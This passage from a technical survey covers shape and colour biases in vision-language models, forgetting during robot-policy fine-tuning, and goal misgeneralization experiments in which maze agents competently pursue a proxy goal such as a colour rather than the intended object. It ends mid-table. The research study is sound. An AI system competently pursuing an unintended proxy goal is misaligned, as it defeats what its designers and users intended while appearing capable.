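Words can also affect whether a model applies a new name by shape or by colour. *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities* (Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three VLMs (a Gemini, a GPT and a Claude model) on toy objects with invented names. A green cube might be a "dax" and a yellow sphere a "fep". The model had to name a yellow cube, which matches the dax in shape and the fep in colour. The models generally went by shape, and did so more strongly when the examples were photographs than when they were written descriptions.

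In the written version, the models leaned towards whichever feature the description mentioned first, perhaps because people tend to mention the informative feature first. The preference for shape also varied with the task. When asked to find the odd one out, Claude leaned towards shape more strongly with text than with pictures, the reverse of its behaviour with invented names.

### Shapes that have no name

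Recognising an unfamiliar outline is harder than naming a cat. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) tested recognition of unfamiliar outlines separately, using a dataset called LAS&T. They automatically cut irregular shapes out of natural photographs by thresholding one colour channel and keeping a connected region. Each test image has four panels, and the model must choose which of the last three contains the same shape as the first. The matching shape may differ in colour, pattern, background or orientation. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33.

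The table gives the share of correct answers over 500 images per condition. DINOv2 is an encoder trained on pictures without captions. The researchers tested DINOv2 and CLIP without a language model, by directly comparing each encoder's descriptions of the panels.

| Observer | New plain colours | New plain colours, rotated | New patterns | New patterns, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
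| Grok-2-vision | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| CLIP alone | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| DINOv2 alone | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

A new plain colour hardly affected performance, but a new pattern on the shape and its background made every model considerably worse. When patterns and rotation were combined, the bare encoders fell close to chance, but the VLMs did not. Some of this gap may come from the VLMs' different encoders, but a language model seems able to find a shape in vectors whose overall similarity mostly reflects pattern.

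Language may help through descriptions. In one variant, Gemini 1.5 Pro described each shape separately, and a second model chose from the descriptions alone. Accuracy in the hardest condition rose from 0.58 to 0.68. The models also did better on outlines of nameable things, such as cars and chairs, where Gemini scored 0.77 in the hardest condition. Small networks trained only on this task scored 1.00, so machine vision can do the task.

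These models are from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones still struggle when the overall form competes with local detail. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,813 images in 12 groups where a viewer has to assemble a whole from misleading or incomplete parts, such as an animal made of typed symbols, a word formed by the layout of a landscape, or letters with pieces missing. Eleven VLMs averaged 18.7% and the best reached 29.7%, while seven people scored 66.4% on a sample. The models averaged 78.4% on 800 ordinary animal photographs.

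The test's design explains part of that gap. The team removed images whose target people could not recognise, which favours people, and a model that correctly described the landscape but missed the hidden word got no credit. Some groups of images also require knowledge of Chinese idioms or famous faces. Even so, the contrast with Athreya and Malladi's study is informative, because most VLMs recognised the silhouettes in that study better than people did. A silhouette has only an outline, whereas a GestaltBench image also contains something else that the model can describe, and the model usually describes that instead.

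### Language as a teacher for vision

Another use of language is to shape the encoder while it learns. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, compared two ways to do this. Explicit guidance adds a penalty to ordinary training on labelled pictures:

penalty = (1/N²) ‖S_v − S_l‖²

For a batch of N pictures, S_v holds the similarity between every pair of image vectors, and S_l holds the similarity between written descriptions of their classes. If the descriptions of cats and dogs are alike, the network has to place pictures of cats near pictures of dogs. Implicit guidance passes the image features through a frozen block from a language model before they reach the classifier, and adds no penalty.

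Explicit guidance helped more with ordinary accuracy, which rose from 58.7% to 65.6% on a set of small photographs, but the tests with shortcuts are closer to the robot's problem.

| Test | No guidance | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds shown on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| Land birds shown on water | 40.8% | 47.6% | 46.1% |
| Women who are not blonde, after training mostly on blonde women | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
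| Ten classes, each with its own colour tint in training | 16.5% | 18.2% | 18.5% |

Guidance weakened the shortcuts, but most of the failures remained, and reliance on the tint barely fell. This is probably because the explicit penalty specifies which classes should be close together but not which visible feature the network should use to group them, so a network that recognises each class by its tint can also satisfy the penalty.

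### What robot training removes

A VLM becomes a VLA through fine-tuning on robot demonstrations. The demonstrations show far fewer objects and scenes than the web does, and the imitation penalty contains no term for retaining other knowledge. The model can therefore lose what it learned from the web, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The way a model outputs movements can add to the forgetting. OpenVLA, the predecessor of OpenVLA-OFT, reuses its language model's rarely used text tokens as codes for movements. Policies such as π0 attach a new action head with random initial weights, and training it can disturb the pretrained parts.

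Three studies measured the loss by asking models ordinary questions about pictures before and after robot training: *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025), *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) and *TwinBrainVLA* (2026). The scores are percentages.

| Model before and after | Questions | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic, OpenVLA | Text within photographs | 42.5 | 0 | Hancock and colleagues |
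| Prismatic, OpenVLA | General multiple choice, in English | 66.2 | 0 | Hancock and colleagues |
| Prismatic, OpenVLA | General multiple choice, in Chinese | 55.7 | 43.0 | Hancock and colleagues |
| PaliGemma, π0.5 | General questions about photographs | 53.8 | 8.2 | Aissi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL, same model after robot training | Whether an object is present, yes or no | 88.9 | 0.04 | *TwinBrainVLA* |

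These drops probably reflect a failure to answer questions as well as any loss of vision. A model that saw nothing and guessed "yes" or "no" would be right about half the time, so a score of 0.04% means that the model had almost stopped giving usable answers. OpenVLA's scores of 0 in English and 43 in Chinese are also hard to explain as a loss of vision. A policy that has learned to output movements may no longer answer questions while its encoder still distinguishes a cup from a knife.

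A fairer test lets the robot answer by moving. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) had OpenVLA place a carrot on whichever board showed a named item, such as a star, a blue shape or a traffic sign. The carrot always started where the arm could grasp it, so that a failure would reflect the choice of board. They also asked the original VLM in words whether it saw the board and where. OpenVLA did substantially worse than the VLM in every category except colour, where it matched the VLM. It did worst on signs, arrows and weather symbols.

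Kachaev and colleagues suggest that colour survives because it is useful for control and common in robot data. If so, robot training wears down some cues more than others, and it may preserve the cue that people treat as incidental. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for shape, since the VLAs tested could still act on simple shapes as well as colours.

There is also some evidence from inside the network. Kachaev and colleagues plotted OpenVLA's internal vectors for "cup", "bottle" and "knife" and found that the three groups overlapped, whereas they were separate in the original VLM. OpenVLA's attention also spread to the background or to distractors. Such plots are suggestive at best, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can create or hide an overlap.

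### Ways to limit the loss

The simplest remedy is to freeze the encoder. *MAPS* (2025) found that this generally improved performance, and that in unfamiliar scenes freezing DINOv2 helped about 5% more than freezing SigLIP. But it warns that freezing alone is unreliable. Grover, Gopalkrishnan and colleagues (2025) keep one frozen encoder beside a trainable one in *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations*, citing earlier work in which a fully frozen encoder reduced performance. They also write movements as ordinary digits and draw half of each training batch from pictures with text.

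In simulated scenes with new backgrounds, lighting, table textures, distractors and camera positions, the full recipe raised OpenVLA's average success rate from 52.4% to 76.6% and π0's from 53.2% to 59.9%. Most of OpenVLA's gain came from the digits and the mixed data, which together reached 73.1% without the extra encoder. Oddly, on this benchmark, OpenVLA without the recipe did better in the altered scenes (52.4%) than in scenes resembling its training data (35.0%).

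Grover and colleagues' real-robot trials bear more directly on wrong-object pursuit. When asked to pick up a knife, OpenVLA succeeded in 36% of trials with the knife alone and 12% with a carrot nearby. With the full recipe, the figures were 64% and 36%. The researchers report that the ordinary policies often reached for the closest object, but they did not count how often. Each condition had 25 trials, so 12% is three successes, and only the direction of the result is reasonably secure.

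Adding image-text data to robot training does not always preserve what the model knew. *TwinBrainVLA* reports that an equal mix failed to prevent the decline. In Hancock and colleagues' comparison, π0.5 scored 10.0% on questions about text in photographs despite training on mixed data, but MolmoAct, also trained on mixed data, scored 57.5%.

Hancock and colleagues avoid the mix. They write each movement as plain text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimetres", and train only small matrices added to the original weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation. Their policy kept over 85% of the original model's performance on picture questions. A control version had the same training but used rare tokens for the digits. It retained about as much of that performance but did worse with the arm, so a policy can retain knowledge that its movements do not use. When told to lift the item above a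 picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, the plain-text version succeeded in 60% of trials and the control in 30%.

The plain-text method has practical drawbacks. Generating actions took a median of 6.1 seconds per cycle, the arm could not rotate its gripper, and a separate Gemini model had to check whether each step was complete.

Other methods try to keep the model close to its starting point. Kachaev and colleagues keep its middle layers close to the output of a frozen vision model, which raised success in unfamiliar scenes by up to 10% (relative). *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) penalizes drift from the original model and trains the policy to predict its actions in language as well.

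Aissi and colleagues repair the policy after training. For each layer, they subtract the VLM's weights W₀ from the policy's and split the difference into independent components, σₖuₖvₖᵀ. They then learn how much of each to keep, a number αₖ between 0 and 1:

W = W₀ + Σ αₖσₖuₖvₖᵀ

The layer is the old VLM's when every αₖ is 0 and the robot policy's when every αₖ is 1. For π0.5, the merged model scored 48.7% on general picture questions, up from 8.2%, and stayed within three percentage points of the original policy on three groups of LIBERO tasks. A plain half-and-half average of PaliGemma and another policy, π0-FAST, failed every LIBERO task. One set of weights can evidently hold both kinds of skill, but recovering the ability to answer general picture questions brought no clear gain on LIBERO. This fits the earlier evidence that a policy can do well on LIBERO without recognising much.

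### General models as robot policies

Skipping robot training avoids the forgetting. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let general models control a simulated two-armed robot on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 tabletop tasks. At each turn the model saw three camera views and chose where the grippers should go, and conventional software worked out the joint movements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 22.5% of 2,100 trials, ahead of all 40 robot policies on the public leaderboard. The best of those averaged 19.3%, and π0.5 averaged 6.9%. The ability is new, as GPT-5.5 completed only 0.9% with the same set-up.

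Astra's results depend heavily on what a task demands. It sorted objects according to a language instruction in 30% of trials, while no robot policy exceeded 0.7%. On tasks that require precision, it succeeded in 4.0% of trials, compared with 20.4% for the policy GalaxeaVLA. In a tile game, Zhang and colleagues show Astra correctly selecting the tile that matches its opponent's, but it completed none of its trials on that task, while GalaxeaVLA completed 90%. In other episodes, Astra seemed to have understood the task but failed because of the height of a lift, the angle of approach or the timing of a correction.

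Astra seems to choose the right object here and then fail at execution, but Zhang and colleagues illustrate this pattern with selected episodes and don't count how often Astra chose correctly. Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the robot policies did not. It is also unclear from the failures whether the problem was poor motor skill, poor perception or an awkward interface. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports a 14% higher success rate for Astra agents with a leaner interface, so the interface probably accounts for some of the difficulty.

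When the instructions are new, trained VLAs seem to fail more often by going for the wrong target than by fumbling the movement. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 90 LIBERO tasks outside their training set and labelled every instruction that produced a failure. In about half of these instructions, the policy misread a phrase such as "the middle bowl". In 25% for OpenVLA-OFT and 22% for π0.5, it took the wrong object, such as a can instead of the milk, although the instruction named the right one directly. In 23% and 22%, it reached the right target but fumbled the movement.

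Kwon and colleagues label the can-for-milk errors "perception failure", but a single annotator assigned the labels based on the robot's behavior, which does not reveal the cause of the errors.

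## When colour or shape becomes the goal

Wrong choices are easier to diagnose in small agents that move through simple mazes than in VLAs. Researchers can decide exactly which features mark the goal, and can train and compare hundreds of agents.

### A wrong goal or a lost ability

Goal misgeneralization covers only failures in which the agent stays capable, so researchers need to distinguish these from a loss of ability. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward, R, the intended objective. If the agent earns little of this reward in the new setting but appears to optimize a different reward, R′, they call R′ its behavioural objective.

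The paper makes "appears to optimize" precise by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, τ. The path may come from an agent pursuing a goal, or from a "device", which has no goal and reacts to what it observes by a fixed rule.

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible rules d

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take path τ, and η(R) is how plausible that goal was beforehand. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and, on average, p_agt is larger than p_dev.

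Langosco and colleagues tried this test on paths through a 20 × 20 grid. Any accessible square could be the goal, and a device could react only to the type of square in front of it. In the table, a smaller number in the middle columns means the explanation fits the path better.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that the path is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
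| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders until it happens to meet a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly identified the wandering path as the only one without a goal. Reward then distinguished the agent that went to the old place from the one that found the new place. But the researchers scripted these paths, so the test has not been tried on the messier behaviour of a trained network. It also requires a list of plausible goals, and the calculations quickly become too large to run in complex environments.

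Langosco and colleagues instead inferred the goal in their video games from behaviour, which can require several tests. In the coin game, the agent might have learned to run to the right or to run to the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far, which suggests it had learned to run right. But the network's critic, which estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values just before the wall. Different parts of the same network can therefore learn different proxies for the intended goal.

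*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that also covers systems trained without rewards, which would include most VLAs. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the agent performs that task well in a given setting, whether or not it represents the goal internally. By this definition, even an image classifier can have the wrong goal. The paper cites one trained on pictures in which wolves always appeared with snow, which then labelled any picture with snow as a wolf.

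They also require that the agent could still do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner past the obstacles while accumulating penalties. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information to notice the mistake.

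The extra requirement affects how to classify a robot that misidentifies an object. Suppose new lighting makes an encoder confuse a mug with a bowl, and the arm neatly picks up the bowl. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, this is probably goal misgeneralization, because the movement is competent but aimed at the wrong object. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, it is goal misgeneralization only if a little more training would fix the confusion. Otherwise, the robot has lost a capability.

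### Shifts that separate a goal from its proxy

A proxy goal is an unintended goal that earns nearly the same reward as the true one during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the kind of change that exposes it. A game level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best at the proxy goal is also best at the true goal. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best at the proxy goal falls short of the best true reward by more than a fixed amount, C. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β when the agent is in use.

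Their first theorem shows when ordinary training permits the wrong goal. Suppose the total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and training can stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Training can therefore stop at this policy if α is no larger than ε. After the shift, such a policy can lose more than βC on average. With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, it loses at most 0.01 in training but can lose more than 0.72 afterwards.

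The theorem shows what training can produce, which may differ from what it usually produces. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the coin game's training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by placing the coin randomly within the last fifth of the level, after which the agent could find it anywhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues build on this with minimax-regret training, which is designed to find distinguishing levels.

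When the goal is always the same object, as in the yellow line experiment, α is zero, and even a perfectly trained agent could be pursuing either the shape or the colour. Which one it pursues depends on which feature the network learns more easily, and partly on chance.

### The yellow line and the yellow gem

In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the agent was a mouse that earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The line's position was random, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a place. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, leaving out those in which it had to cross the red line to reach it. It also occasionally got stuck in a corner.

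Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines. People usually identify objects by shape when shape and texture conflict, so they might well expect the agent to look for lines. But nothing in its training favoured shape over colour.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) reproduced the result and found a flaw in the set-up. The software shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line in about half and the gem in only about 20%. The red line also contained a few yellow pixels, and the gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line. The agent may sometimes have gone to the gem only because it couldn't see the line.

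They therefore built a simpler version, in which every maze was 5 × 5 with no dead ends, both objects were always visible, and all colours were pure. A training run now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. This made it practical to train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes.

Most experiments involved training 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that determined the network's random starting weights and the mazes it trained on. Each agent then faced the same 1,000 new mazes.

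Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured capability by the average number of steps an agent needed to reach either object. A trained agent took 4 and a randomly moving one took 96. They measured preference by the share of episodes in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent can also step on one object by accident on its way to the other, so they made one object invisible to find out how often this happens. Agents heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so a score of 80% for an object indicates a full preference for it. Langosco and colleagues' original 89% is not directly comparable, because they left out episodes with forced crossings.

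On the original textured backgrounds, most of the 100 agents stayed capable and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. So vanishing lines don't fully explain the original finding. But when the line was green, many agents preferred it to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. These agents had all trained on the same task and differed only in their seed.

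### What the colour channels predict

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the split to how computers store colour. A picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, with values from 0 to 255. Pure yellow is red and green together (255, 255, 0), pure red is (255, 0, 0), and black is (0, 0, 0). A person sees yellow as a single colour, but the agent has to find the line in the separate grids, and either the red or the green grid would be enough.

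Suppose an agent learned to find the line in the green channel. On a black background, a red line has a green value of 0, the same as the background, so this agent cannot detect it. The yellow gem has a green value of 255, the same as the yellow line in training, so the agent goes to the gem. An agent that uses the red channel can detect both objects at equal brightness, so only shape distinguishes them.

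The table applies this reasoning to agents that learned to reach a yellow line on black. It assumes that the agent goes to the familiar shape where both objects look equally bright.

| Choice | Agent that uses the red channel | Agent that uses the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Detects both, goes to the line | Detects only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects both, goes to the line |
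| Blue line or yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects only the gem |
| Red line or green line | Detects only the red line | Detects only the green line |

The green-channel agent would therefore seem colour-biased if tested only with a red line and shape-biased if tested only with a green line, although it always looks for the same thing.

The results support much of this account. Agents responded much more similarly to red and green lines on black backgrounds than on textured ones, as expected if the textures' uneven colours had caused the earlier difference. When agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels.

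Ramanauskas and Şimşek then checked whether the same agents behaved consistently across tests. An agent that prefers the green line to the red one probably uses the green channel, so it should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. It usually did. A straight line fitted to the two preferences had an R² of 0.56, so the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in the second.

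Measurement noise is too small to explain the remaining 44%, since each preference came from 1,000 mazes and should vary by only a percentage point or two by chance. Part of it may come from agents that use both channels. These agents would have no strong preference between a red and a green line, but they might still choose the gem over the red line, because the gem is bright in both channels and the red line in only one. A linear fit would capture this pattern poorly.

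Other results are harder to explain by colour channels. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. The first choice suggests that it used the green channel, but then it should have chosen the gem over the red line. It may also have learned something about shape. With textured backgrounds and a blue line, some agents lost much of their ability to reach either object, even though the gem should have been easy to detect.

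Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on black. Red appears in only one channel, so they expected all of these agents to learn the same thing and go by shape when offered a yellow line or a red gem. Instead, about half went for the gem, which the researchers say they cannot explain. One possibility is that the agents had learned to avoid objects with green in them. The researchers suggest something similar for another test, in which these agents may have treated green and blue lines as walls.

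A random seed can occasionally produce a very unusual agent. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line on black, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines were red, green or blue. Testing only a few agents would almost certainly have missed both.

The colour-channel account also makes it harder to distinguish misreading an object from having the wrong goal. An agent that uses only the green channel effectively can't see the red line, which sounds like a failure of vision. But the red values do reach the network, and training didn't require it to use them. The same training shaped both what the agent detects and what it pursues, so there may be no boundary inside it between perception and goal.

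### When shape outweighs colour

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained similar maze agents and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Each goal was a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring, which gives 12 combinations. They trained one agent on each combination, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal that was red or black. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 trained on one goal and 96 on two.

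The tests used pairs drawn from 24 objects, some of which had a new colour (green) or a new shape (a circle or a hollow diamond). Each agent had 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs. An episode ended after 200 steps if the agent had reached neither object.

Training had never required the agents to choose between two goals, so their choices could have been inconsistent. To find out, Brown and Young used Elo scores, the rating system for chess players. Each object gets one score V for a given agent, and the predicted probability of choosing A over B is

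1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 200 points, for example, predicts that the agent will choose A 76% of the time. The scores work only if choices are roughly consistent. If an agent preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses, no set of scores could describe its preferences. The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. For 89.73% of the held-out pairs, they correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often. That figure excludes near-ties and includes another 190 agents, most of them trained with a distractor present.

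Even agents with consistent preferences did not always pursue objects actively. The average object scored below the option of reaching nothing, so agents often ran out of time instead of going to an unfamiliar object. Agents whose training goals had included a wider range of features pursued more of the test objects.

Brown and Young compared features by averaging the scores of all objects with each feature. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. But shape did not always outweigh colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. If Brown and Young had used only diamonds, they might have concluded that such agents favour colour over shape.

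Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals after later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still valued blue things and diamonds. When two successive goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature even more and learned less about the new feature. For instance, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross, because the first agent could already reach the new goal by going for red.

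### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young turned these patterns into a method for predicting an agent's preferences from its training history alone, which they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million network weights with ten hidden numbers, w. The value of an object with features φ is

v = φ · Sw

where the matrix S sets how quickly the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects others. The predicted probability that the agent reaches the object, when it is the only one present, is e^v / (1 + e^v). The method simulates training by adjusting w until the goal's value reaches a fixed target. If there is a second goal, the simulation continues from there.

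In a simplified version where features don't affect one another, each round of training divides the gap between the goal's current value and the target among the goal's features, in proportion to their strengths. Suppose the target is 13 and the strengths are 9 for cross, 4 for red and 4 for diamond, which are close to the fitted values of 8.9, 4.5 and 3.5. The goal and feature values all start at zero.

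| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Red diamond only | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 8.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

In the last row, the red cross is already worth 6.5 when the second round begins, because the agent values red. Only 6.5 of the target remains, and the cross shape gains 4.5 of it while red gains 2. The cross shape ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training, red becomes stronger, and the diamond keeps its value. Given a choice between a green diamond and a blue cross, this agent would go to the diamond, although its latest training rewarded only crosses.

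The full method uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object, it identified the preferred object in 79% of the pairs that weren't near-ties. A version that considered only the last goal got 72%. One that included both goals but ignored their order did almost as well as the full method, so order probably explains little of the variation overall. The researchers calculated these scores on the same agents they used to fit the method, but its error was hardly higher on held-out agents.

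### Why the studies disagree

The two maze studies used different colours, shapes and backgrounds, any of which could explain why one found choices driven by colour and the other by shape. Brown and Young used no yellow objects. Their red, green and blue each occupy a single channel, so no two of them share a channel, whereas yellow shares one with red.

The background may matter even more. On Ramanauskas and Şimşek's black backgrounds, a red line disappears from the green channel. Brown and Young's agents had to distinguish black objects from the floor, so the floor can't have been black. On a white floor, red and blue objects both look dark in the green channel. An agent that used that channel could find either object but would have to tell them apart by shape.

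The shapes also differ in how distinctive they are, and a thin diagonal line may be a weaker cue than a cross. Brown and Young's results for the diamond show how much distinctiveness can matter.

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, while Ramanauskas and Şimşek usually trained 100 per condition. Brown and Young argue that their many related sequences serve a similar purpose. That seems reasonable for averages, such as the overall strength of crosses, but less so for comparing the red cross with the red diamond, which involves only two agents. Either agent might have behaved differently with another seed.

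An older experiment suggests that the mix of training tasks can also determine whether an agent goes by colour or shape. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017) trained agents in a simulated room to bump into whichever of two objects matched a single word. They borrowed their test from research on children. For example, the invented word "dax" might always refer to a black pencil during training, so it could mean either the colour or the shape. The agent then had to find a "dax" in a room with a blue pencil and a black fork.

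Agents that had otherwise learned only colour words strongly favoured colour. More surprisingly, so did agents that had learned eight colour words and eight shape words. Agents that had learned 20 shape words and no colour words clearly preferred shape. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour has an advantage because it is directly available in the pixel values, whereas the network has to work out shape.

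Hill and colleagues contrast this with the shape bias that *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had found in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They attribute that bias to the training data rather than the type of network, because most ImageNet categories differ more in shape than in colour. A year later, Geirhos and colleagues found a texture bias in similar networks. The two findings are compatible, because a network can rely on texture more than shape and on shape more than colour. Brown and Young cite the 2017 finding in support of their own, but the comparison is loose, since their agents were trained from random weights, without ImageNet.

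### From small agents to pretrained robots

These experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong feature and pursue it competently, even when every reward it received was correct. They give much less evidence of how often this happens. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and the maze studies likewise used objects chosen to separate colour from shape.

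Pretraining could make this problem either smaller or larger for robots. A maze agent learns to see from scratch using only one or two goals, so it may need only a single colour channel. A pretrained encoder has learned from a vast range of photographs, and it would have done badly if it had ignored the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also point out that real scenes rarely contain pure one-channel or two-channel colours. The failure in which a red line vanishes is therefore unlikely in a VLA.

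An instruction can also remove some of the ambiguity. A robot told to fetch a mug receives a word that its language model learned from many mugs of different colours, whereas the maze agent never received the word "line". This helps only if the policy still depends on that word after robot training, and often it does not.

If every mug in the demonstrations is red, the goal could be mugs or red objects, however good the encoder is. Pretraining can only make one reading more likely. Brown and Young's results suggest that what an agent learned earlier strongly affects which feature it picks up next, but their agents' earlier training also consisted of reaching objects in mazes. Learning to describe photographs is very different and may not give an agent anything like a preference for reaching one object over another.

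*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that the pretrained model matters. The researchers trained several VLAs on the same two LIBERO tasks, which involved bowls in different places. The camera position differed between the tasks, so a policy could tell them apart by the view and ignore the instruction. The researchers then swapped the camera positions and measured the shortcut rate, the share of episodes in which the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl.

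SmolVLA took no shortcuts, although it is a much smaller VLA than π0 and π0.5. Replacing its pretrained vision-language model with PaliGemma, which π0 uses, produced the highest shortcut rate among the SmolVLA variants. With Qwen2.5-VL, which had the best average score on ordinary vision-language tests, the robot policy also took the shortcut often. So a model that is better at answering questions about pictures won't necessarily make a robot more likely to follow instructions.

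A low shortcut rate doesn't guarantee success. SmolVLA took no shortcuts even when its action head started from random weights, but only with earlier training on robot actions did it complete any swapped tasks at each of the three sizes of camera difference. The misleading feature was the camera's viewpoint, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same pretrained models would favour an object's colour or its shape.

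Maze experiments with many seeds are also a reason to be cautious about any single robot policy. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold after retraining with a new seed. They cite earlier work in which larger language models with the same training but different seeds also behaved differently in unfamiliar tests. A VLA starts from pretrained weights, which removes one source of randomness, but its new action head and the order of its training data can still vary. Researchers would have to train several copies to find out whether a preference for red mugs comes from the training method or from chance in one run.

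Real robots sometimes choose an object of the wrong colour even when the instruction names the right one. In a block-moving task in *FAVR* (2026), a VLA with a pretrained vision-language model failed ten times before the researchers applied their method, and in three of those failures it chose a block of the wrong colour. These three errors alone aren't enough to determine why it did so.

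## What robots do when appearance changes

Researchers have tested robot policies in thousands of scenes with new lighting and textures, moved cameras and extra objects. Most of these experiments record only whether the robot completed its task. Fewer studies record which object the gripper approached or moved, and those mostly vary the surrounding objects and the wording of the instruction rather than the lighting or textures.

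### Seven ways to alter a scene

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated 14,000 altered versions of the 40 standard LIBERO tasks, 2,000 for each of seven kinds of change, and tested ten VLAs on them.

Three of the seven kinds of change alter the image without moving anything. Background changes replace the texture of the walls, floor or work surface. Lighting changes vary the light's colour, direction and highlights, and whether objects cast shadows. Noise adds blur, fog or distortion like that of patterned glass. The other four move the external camera, start the arm in a different pose, rewrite the instruction, or change the layout by adding objects or moving the target.

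The table gives success rates in percent for eight of the policies. Nora, UniVLA and WorldVLA are further VLAs with publicly available weights.

| Policy | Unaltered | Background | Light | Noise | Layout | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 59.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 92.5 | 68.2 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 16.8 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 78.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 15.8 |
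| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 66.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 4.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 50.5 | 31.0 | 17.6 | 63.9 | 4.0 |
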